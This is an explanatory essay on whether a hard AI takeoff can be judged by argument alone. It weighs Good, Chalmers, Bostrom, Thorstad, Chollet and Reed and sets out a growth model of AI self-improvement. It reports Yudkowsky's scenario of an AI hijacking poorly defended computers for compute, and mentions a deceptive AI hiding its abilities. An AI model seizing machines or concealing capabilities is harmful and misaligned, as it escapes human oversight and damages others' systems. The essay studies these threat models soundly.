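# Judging a hard AI takeoff by argument, without a track record

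## What is a hard takeoff, and what would it mean to judge one without a track record?

A takeoff is the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as a human to AI that is far more capable. A hard takeoff, which some writers call a fast takeoff or "foom", lasts minutes to months, too short for people outside the project to respond. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, with visible effects along the way. No hard takeoff has happened, so those who expect one argue mostly from general premises about intelligence and feedback.

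The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in 1993 as the singularity. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length on the blog Overcoming Bias, and much of the later writing on takeoff speed builds on their debate.

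By late 2026, part of the loop that Good imagined is in place. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that AI already helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, and that the leading companies increasingly talk about using AI to design and build its own successors. People now dispute how fast such a loop can run and how far it can go.

### The scenario and its terms

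In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes one scenario. An AI runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and can improve its own design, but so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. It therefore studies the machine code of operating systems and routers, finds the weak points, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years of work shrink to five, and every improvement along the way shortens the time left. Yudkowsky compares this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same material can start a chain reaction. Hanson, replying to the posts that followed Yudkowsky's *True Sources of Disagreement*, summarized the scenario as a single AI growing, within roughly a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over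 the world.

In the usual story, a hard takeoff comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of improving AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where an AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing its own files, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. "Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term for recursive self-improvement in which progress keeps accelerating. Even an explosion need not be a hard takeoff, since progress could accelerate over twenty years, giving people time to observe it. Superintelligence, the usual end point of these stories, is AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

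The starting point is harder to fix. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, and recent events support this. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's AI system Claude and released as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour. But a takeoff concerns ability across nearly all intellectual work, and a system may pass the best humans in mathematics well before it passes them at running a laboratory or a company. "Human level" therefore covers a wide range of ability, and two careful observers could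 time the same takeoff quite differently.

### How fast is fast?

In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In the definitions AI Impacts quotes, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, has only two classes, with hard takeoffs lasting minutes, days or months and soft ones lasting years or decades. Some of Bostrom's moderate takeoffs are therefore hard by LessWrong's definition, such as one lasting three months, while others are soft, such as one lasting three years.

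These boundaries matter because they affect what people have time to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, researchers can test AIs that are slightly below human level, see how they respond, and bring governments in. In a fast one, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, with no chance of trial and error on the actual system. The exact number of weeks therefore matters less than it seems, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that the argument would still hold for a takeoff of two years. A two-year takeoff is soft by duration, but many international treaties take longer than that to negotiate.

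Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff, proposed a test that uses world output instead of a measure of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, so it grows by just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Past accelerations have nearly all been gradual in this sense. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a span four times as long, and found only two candidates, both before 3,000 BC.

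*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much. Four years before that year begins, AI produces about 1 percent of what humans produce. Over those four years, AI growth alone nearly doubles world output, and ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet in five years AI goes from about 1 percent of world output to three quarters of it.

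The test also measures economic output rather than a hard takeoff itself, and output can lag behind what AI can do. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky objects that regulators may keep capable systems off the market and that a deceptive AI may hide its abilities, so growth could stay ordinary until very late. A four-year doubling also doesn't rule out a later burst. The economy could boom from 2030 to 2034, and a week-long leap to superintelligence could follow in 2035. Christiano's slow takeoff is a claim about how much the world changes before the most powerful systems arrive, which leaves open how quickly things move afterwards.

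### Jumps, leads and final height

Speed is one property people associate with the phrase "hard takeoff". Another is discontinuity, a jump off the earlier trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines it as a sudden step either in what AI can do or in the rate at which that changes. A takeoff can be fast without such a step. If ability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and keeps accelerating this way, it grows enormously before the end of the second year while staying on the same curve. A slow takeoff can also contain jumps, for example if a surprising breakthrough brings ten years' worth of progress at once and little follows for a decade. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, suggests treating continuity as a measure of surprise, and notes that writers often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably.

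The same progress may look like a jump on one graph and a smooth line on another. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of growth never changes, but nobody watching society would call the process gradual.

Localisation is the separate question of whether one project pulls far ahead of all the others. CeSIA calls this polarity and distinguishes a unipolar takeoff, which has one dominant system or organisation, from a multipolar one, in which several advance together. Speed makes a large lead more likely. A project three months ahead of its rival is about a fifth more capable if ability doubles every year, but about eight thousand times more capable if it doubles every week. A takeoff could still be fast everywhere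 at once if the decisive methods were public and computing power widely spread. Yudkowsky did not find that version reassuring, because he thought many AIs could coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems.

Takeoffs also differ in final height, which is how far the rise goes before it levels off. Ord points out that curves which shoot upwards in a model will stop matching reality at some point, and that the true path may flatten at some upper limit. A system that goes from average human ability to that of the best human experts over a weekend, and then stalls, has risen very fast without becoming superintelligent. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about height and starting point as much as about speed. Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario needed an AI's total capacity to do things to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, which within a week means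 a doubling about every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right. He proposed some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude up to the invention of advanced nanotechnology, with more to follow.

Keeping these properties separate is useful because an argument for one seldom supports the others. Recursive self-improvement is the clearest example. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that it is a reason to expect rapid progress once AI reaches human level, but not by itself a reason to expect a jump, because AI that speeds up research a little should come before AI that speeds it up a lot. An argument for a jump also needs the premise that self-improvement hardly works below some threshold and works very well above it.

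### What "no track record" can mean

Critics of the hard takeoff often say that it has no track record. They may mean that the event has never happened, that nobody has tested the theory behind it on similar cases, or that the people forecasting it have no history of being right. Almost everyone is willing to cross a new bridge, which lacks the first kind of record but can have the other two. No lorry has crossed it before opening day, but engineers have checked the formulas for load and stress against thousands of other bridges, and the firm that built it may have put up forty that still stand.

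A hard takeoff has no precedent, and no amount of research can supply one before the event. Yudkowsky acknowledged this limitation, writing that if he had seen the outcome on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead. Without precedents, there is no base rate, the share of similar situations in which the event followed. The lack of precedent does not show that a hard takeoff is impossible, since every kind of event that has occurred had a first occurrence.

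Only some parts of a hard takeoff theory can be tested today. The claim that AI will go from human level to superintelligence in a week can't be checked until AI reaches human level. But people can already study whether better AI speeds up AI research, and whether research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. A theory of takeoff can therefore build a track record on related cases, provided its supporters say which cases it covers and what it implies for them.

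The forecasters' own record is a separate kind of evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that people are consistently overconfident in their estimates about things that are abstract and far away, and that AI researchers give different timescales depending on how the question is worded. If so, a confident forecast is weak evidence, whether it predicts a hard takeoff or rules one out. But a poor forecaster can still have a sound argument, so the record matters most to readers who cannot check the argument and have to decide whom to trust.

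This distinction came up in a 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson said that thousands of specialists had spent decades vetting models of economic growth and were in the best position to judge. Yudkowsky replied that their professional experience was entirely about humans, and asked which parts of the models they had vetted and with what evidence. Hanson mainly appealed to the profession's standing, while Yudkowsky wanted to see the tests. It is fair to ask about both, and a good answer about one does not settle the other.

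### Coherent, possible, plausible, probable

Judging the case on its merits also requires knowing what it is supposed to establish. The weakest verdict is that a hard takeoff is coherent, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. A spaceship that travels faster than light is coherent in this sense, although known physics forbids it. A hard takeoff is possible if nothing in the laws of nature or the workings of computers rules it out. It is plausible if it is possible, a known mechanism could bring it about from something like the present situation, and there is no strong reason to think the mechanism will fail. It is probable if it is more likely than not.

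A plausible risk can be worth acting on even when it is improbable. People insure their houses against fire, though a fire in any given house this year is quite unlikely. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano favours a slow takeoff but puts the chance of a fast one at about a third. Someone who accepts that figure thinks a fast takeoff is less likely than not, but still has good reason to prepare for it.

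Writers on the subject move between these verdicts, sometimes within a page. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which is stronger than probable. Ord says only that the feedback loop might be able to produce one under certain conditions. Yudkowsky described his method as asking whether anything prohibits each outcome, not what will happen, which tests for possibility. But in *Hard takeoff* he also makes a claim about probability, that a soft takeoff is unlikely because it would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

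A commenter on that post objected that Yudkowsky had just called it hopeless to predict the course of a takeoff in numbers, and asked whether he should therefore say he did not know what would happen. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go differs from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The reply is fair, since one can know that the gap is small without knowing the asteroid's path. But it works only if a soft takeoff likewise requires a narrow range of conditions, which depends on how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

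## What are the premises of the argument, and which of them are conceptual?

Every argument for an intelligence explosion depends on an assumption about how much each improvement in AI helps with the next. I. J. Good left this assumption unstated in 1965, the philosopher David Chalmers named it in 2010, and Nick Bostrom built it into a formula in 2014. Their arguments also contain conceptual premises, which people can defend by analysis, mathematics or general knowledge without measuring any AI system. Few of the premises are purely conceptual, and those few give the conclusion little support.

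### Good's argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, inferred an intelligence explosion from an "ultraintelligent" machine in one step. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities also surpasses them at designing machines. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later writers often leave out this proviso, but Vinge includes it when quoting the sentence in *The coming technological singularity*.

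A machine that is better than people at everything is, by definition, better at design. But Good starts with a machine that is already far beyond human ability, so his argument begins roughly where a takeoff ends. It also leaves open how much better the next machine would be, how long it would take to build, and when the first one would be built. Good separately forecast, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They didn't, but the forecast wasn't part of the argument, so its failure doesn't refute the argument.

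### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that it starts at human level. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
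3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a government ban, or an AI deciding that a successor would not be in its interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or active prevention. The qualification matters a good deal for takeoff speed. Chalmers also counts limited resources as a defeater, so someone who expects a shortage of computing power to stall progress can still accept all three premises.

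He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments concern what people can do in principle, and "before long" means within centuries, so the premise could be true even if the work is very difficult.

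The second premise rests on the idea of an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more exactly only gives a more exact copy. Ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution look more promising, because their makers can usually find something to improve. Once a method counts as extendible, AI+ follows almost by definition. Whether a method can be improved "easily" is a factual question, since one that improved quickly up to human level might become very hard to improve at that point. Chalmers finds that unlikely, because nothing suggests that human intelligence is a natural stopping point.

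For the third premise, let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, AI₂ can create an AI₃ in the same way, and so on, then enough steps will reach AI++. Each step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold until AI++ is reached, which takes 49 steps if each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator and AI++ means a hundredfold increase.

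The thesis could still fail well before that. Suppose that a gain of 10 percent makes possible a next gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they raise intelligence by only about 21 percent. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this kind of objection in a symposium on Chalmers's paper. In a second paper, *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition that requires every step to be at least δ. This answers the formal point, but the argument then depends on whether steps of that size will remain available. Chalmers accepts that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this question, and regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

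In the same reply, Chalmers discusses a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. A superteacher is a teacher trained to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a teaching explosion would follow. Schools have existed for thousands of years without a teaching explosion. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, the form alone can't make Good's conclusion believable. Chalmers suggests that the two cases may differ because pupils' brains have limits that no teacher can remove, and because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. We have to learn from AI design itself whether it escapes similar limits.

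### How soon is "soon after"?

Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades. He adds that years would not be an unreasonable guess, and that some people would say days for the step from AI+ to AI++, but his argument assumes only decades. His conclusion would still be true if the step from AI to AI+ took thirty years and the step to AI++ took another thirty. That would be a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definition and a slow one by Bostrom's.

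To get anything faster, Chalmers adds what he calls an ancillary premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own. If each of the 49 steps of 10 percent requires two years of work and every system works at the same speed, the steps take 98 years. If each system is also twice as fast as the one before, as in one of Chalmers's examples, the first step takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and all 49 are over in less than four years. The first four steps take nearly all of that time and raise intelligence by about 46 percent. The other 45 take less than three months and supply the rest of the hundredfold rise.

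Chalmers acknowledges that physics would eventually stop the doubling of speed, but even if it stopped at a thousandfold increase, the last 39 steps would fit into four weeks. A delay that faster thinking can't shorten makes a bigger difference. If every step needs a month-long training run, however fast the designers think, the 49 runs alone take just over four years. The proportionality thesis is true in all of these cases, so a hard takeoff requires a separate premise about generation time, the time from one improved AI to the next. That time depends on how long it takes to run experiments, train systems and manufacture chips.

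### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom splits the speed of improvement into two quantities:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by quality, so that an hour of a good researcher's time counts for more than an hour of a poor one's. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, marks the formula as true by definition. Similarly, a crew's tunnelling speed equals its digging effort divided by the resistance of the rock. This is indisputable, but predicting when the tunnel will open also requires knowing something about the rock.

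Bostrom's forecast depends on how he thinks the two quantities will change. He expects optimisation power to rise, at first because human-level AI attracts money and researchers, and later because the AI does much of the work itself. "Crossover" is his term for the point at which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary product is from this point. If Google made searching 10 percent faster, and its employees spent half a percent of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05 percent of its time, and the next improvement would arrive only very slightly sooner. An AI that did most of its maker's research would speed up the next improvement far more.

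Bostrom thinks recalcitrance will probably fall, because a project might buy much more hardware, let its AI read the whole internet, or find one last insight that makes all the other parts work. A commenter on the guide objects that a project would probably have used anything so easy and helpful before its AI reached human level. The commenter was right about reading, because language models were trained on much of the internet while they were still well below human level at most work. Recalcitrance may also rise as a system improves, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows that growth can then become linear.

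### An audit of the premises

The table lists the premises that an argument for a hard takeoff needs, including some that its defenders leave unstated.

| Premise | Can analysis alone defend it? | Fact about the world that it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task surpasses them at designing machines (Good) | Yes, by definition | None, but the size of the advantage stays open |
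| People will build human-level AI (Chalmers) | In part, from the brain being a machine | Engineers can match what the brain does at a price they can pay |
| The method that reaches human level is extendible (Chalmers) | In part | Easy improvements remain at human level |
| More intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing AI (Chalmers) | No | Designers improve at least as fast as the next step gets harder |
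| Enough steps of a fixed ratio reach superintelligence (Chalmers) | Yes, by arithmetic | Some meaningful measure of intelligence has ratios |
| Skill at designing AI brings other abilities with it (Chalmers) | No | Abilities carry over from AI research to other work |
| No defeater intervenes (Chalmers) | No | People and AIs want successors and have the resources to make them |
| Each generation takes little time | No | Experiments, training and manufacturing are quick |
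| Improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance (Bostrom) | Yes, by definition | None, but the formula gives no forecast until someone estimates both quantities |
| Recalcitrance stays low up to superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | Cheap improvements do not run out on the way |

Analysis can fully establish only the premises that are definitions or arithmetic. These would be just as true in a world where AI stalled slightly above human level, so they can't show that the actual world is different. Analysis is still useful for working out which facts to look for. A critic who accepts the proportionality thesis but expects slow training runs has little disagreement with Chalmers but a great deal with Yudkowsky's week-long scenario.

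The arithmetic also requires a scale on which one system can be 10 percent more intelligent than another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a "linear model" on which all intelligent beings can be roughly placed on a single line, and notes that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on it. An AI that fails at obvious tasks and excels at hard ones has no clear place on such a line. Chalmers also notes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps the logarithm of the first, for which it fails.

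Chalmers makes the argument much less dependent on any theory of intelligence by replacing intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can make systems that are even better programmers. H is something people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science. If a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H, and G explodes, H will explode too. But the argument now needs a link between G and H, and Chalmers agrees that the strength of this link is an open question. He weakens the requirement by noting that a system with a great deal of G needn't have H itself, as long as it can build something that does.

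### Will the gains keep coming?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This claim is stronger than Chalmers's official conclusion, but close to what a hard takeoff requires. One of Thorstad's five objections is about the burden of proof, since he holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The other four are reasons to expect growth to slow.

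Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back: the easy fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer. Studies of several fields suggest that ideas do get harder to find, and Thorstad argues that the cause lies in the problems and not in the researchers, so handing the work to AI won't remove it. The best reply is compatible with all of this. In a self-improving system, each discovery increases the number or skill of the AI researchers, and if their ability to find ideas grows faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find, progress speeds up. Thorstad gives a good reason to expect ideas to get harder to find, but the outcome depends on how much harder, and only measurement can settle that.

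Bottlenecks would also limit progress. If engineers speed up nine tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole computation becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects mines, factories and power supplies to impose a similar limit, since nobody will make them thousands of times more efficient overnight. The mathematics is certain, but it applies only to a process whose parts stay the same. Designers can sometimes find a different process that avoids the slow part, as email avoids the post. A rise of many orders of magnitude seems to require them to do this every time, and it is less clear that they could. Even so, a tenfold speedup would let AI research do ten years' work in one.

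Thorstad adds that chips are approaching physical limits. The best ones have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more creates problems with power and heat. Such limits mean that growth must end, but not that it will end soon. Chalmers thinks there is little reason to believe that human thought is near the limit of what physics allows, and that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. If the limit is far above human level, a hard takeoff could still happen before growth ends.

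The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

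But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady climb in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and this is arguably one. A straight line on a chart of Elo ratings is therefore poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. The exponential growth in odds doesn't support the case for an explosion either, since nobody has shown that the odds of winning at chess are related to the ability to design AI.

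Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design anything comparable.

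Chalmers can answer the charge of confusion, because his reformulated argument can use design ability as G and leave intelligence out. AI systems now help write the code for their successors, so people can study that ability directly instead of guessing at it from Turing's case. He has much less to say about the single observation. His argument needs dozens of steps if each adds only 10 percent, and an example from the start of the curve can't show that later steps will be as large.

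Thorstad argues that Bostrom's scenarios don't support so large a conclusion. An AI that absorbs the Library of Congress will know more, but humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. One clever insight might produce superintelligence, but suggesting this mostly restates what Bostrom wants to establish. Thorstad's most detailed criticism concerns Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bostrom reasons that if AI doubled in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, recalcitrance must have been falling in proportion. Thorstad answers that the effort was nowhere near constant, since by 2014 a doubling took about eighteen times as much research as it had in 1971.

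The correction is right, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, whereas Thorstad's figure is effort per doubling. At Moore's rate, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start. The later doubling took eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. If intelligence kept pace with transistor counts, recalcitrance fell steeply, as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's case against him therefore rests mainly on the claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware, which again depends on how one measures intelligence.

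Thorstad shows that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has established that there will be sustained, very fast growth, but he doesn't show that such growth won't happen. In the abstract of the working paper, Thorstad (2022), he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the version that a journal accepted, he calls them "undersupported", which fits his arguments better.

### Does intelligence depend on its setting?

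The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the view that a system has intelligence by itself. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary of his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He holds that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation, and that the environment currently limits it. In an AI Podcast interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he again objected to the definition of intelligence implicit in the idea of an intelligence explosion.

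His view exposes a weak point in Chalmers's third premise. AI₁ is more intelligent than any single human, but its creator will be a company with thousands of employees, who rely on chips, software and published research from many thousands more. To make its successor without help, AI₁ would have to outdo that whole network, and being somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent person in it may not be enough.

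Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) answered Chollet's complaint that believers in the explosion treat intelligence as a superpower, with almost supernatural control over its surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The comparison has some force against Chollet. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human city doesn't become an engineer, so the brain must contribute a great deal. Yudkowsky also pointed out that recursive self-improvement is only one possible source of rapid gains, since computers had recently become much better at Go without anything he would call a self-improving AI.

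Chalmers gives a more practical answer to similar objections. If intelligence needs a body or a culture, engineers can give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. An AI trained on human writing also starts with much of human culture, and a company with one AI+ can run many copies of it, which could divide up the work as human researchers do. An intelligence explosion therefore still seems possible. These points support a hard takeoff less, because even fast thinkers need time to build laboratories, factories and working institutions. Chollet's objection is thus weak against a conclusion that allows decades, but considerably stronger against a scenario that allows a week.

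### Does skill at AI research bring other skills?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a related case about AI as companies build it today. It argues that even if AI took over AI research completely, superintelligence across all domains would not follow quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without a matching gain in what it can do outside. In Chalmers's terms, G would explode without an explosion in most kinds of H.

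Reed starts from the observation that AI systems get good at what they practise. Programming suits them because code is the work itself, and the internet has an enormous amount of it. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice, and training an AI on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Companies therefore lack the data for practising most valuable tasks and have to get it by putting their systems to work in the economy, which is slow and expensive.

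The usual reply is that better AI will learn from less data. Reed answers that this doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. He doesn't think simulated practice solves this either, since an AI can't easily judge its own progress at a task it doesn't yet understand. He points out that even in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how millions of customers will respond to a product that doesn't exist yet, and a simulator's answer would be made up.

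Benthall reached a similar result in 2017 with a more formal model. An ideal reasoner can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy can't go beyond perfect, and speed can't go beyond what the hardware allows. The reasoner holds its starting assumptions before seeing any evidence, so it has no intelligent way to improve them. That leaves data, which it has to get from the world. The model is sound, but it shows only that self-modification has limits, not that present systems are close to them. An AI that used existing data perfectly might be far ahead of every human scientist.

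Recent progress in mathematics fits Reed's account quite well. An AI can use a proof checker to find out whether its proof is correct, without any contact with customers, patients or voters, so it can practise mathematics inside a data centre. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that AI will soon be equally good at running a company. It does show how far practice can go where a computer can check the answers, and there may be more such subjects than Reed's emphasis on programming suggests.

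The best objection to Reed is that an AI leaving the data centre doesn't have to know every job in advance if it can learn each one very quickly on arrival. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learning method, or tell whether it worked, without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, because AI companies have access to the outside world and could test a learning method on subjects deliberately kept out of its training. If it quickly mastered a hundred unfamiliar subjects, there would be good reason to expect the same of the next. Thousands of copies could also gather experience at once and share it, though some kinds of experience would still take as long as they do now, such as a drug trial that follows patients for five years.

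Reed's conclusion is also about ability in all domains, but an AI might not need that to be dangerous. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets its extra computing power by breaking into poorly defended machines. A company can build a realistic network of computers inside a data centre, let an AI attack it millions of times, and know each time whether the attack succeeded. Hacking is therefore among the skills an isolated AI could practise best. Even if Reed is right that such an AI would be hopeless at curing Alzheimer's disease or managing a large company, it could still take over many computers before it learned to do either.

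## What can mathematics alone say about the speed of self-improvement?

In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement will probably either die out or explode, because steady progress would require a coincidence. He compared self-improvement to reinvesting interest. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest gains the same amount every year, while someone who reinvests it gains a larger amount each year. Human researchers improve computers with brains that stay much the same, but an AI that improves its own design is reinvesting its gains. He wrote that it would be odd if Moore's law, which was exponential under human researchers, stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research.

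On this view, an AI's progress slows to a stop if each improvement leads to too little further improvement, and accelerates sharply if each leads to too much. Gradual progress requires diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength throughout, a narrow range that Yudkowsky called the "soft takeoff keyhole". He offered no way to calculate how narrow it is, but a standard economic model of research makes the argument precise enough to check.

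### Putting AI researchers into a growth model

Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

**dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)**

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. L is the number of researchers, δ is how productive each one is, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because those working at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff, every doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so if β is 1, the growth rate halves each time.

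Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives:

**dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)**

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is just a constant, k, and the equation becomes:

**dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β**

Each doubling of A now doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, then p is above 1, growth speeds up, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last.

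Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the same balance with a different number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p.) We can write r in terms of λ and β if research labour and efficiency are both growing at steady rates. Each doubling of labour multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. These effects must cancel for growth to stay steady, so efficiency must double λ/β times for each doubling of labour. When labour grows steadily, total research doubles as often as labour does, so r = λ/β.

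Since β is positive, λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so r and p always cross 1 together. But r alone doesn't determine how sharply growth accelerates. With r = 3 and no duplicated effort, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, r is still 3, but each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before.

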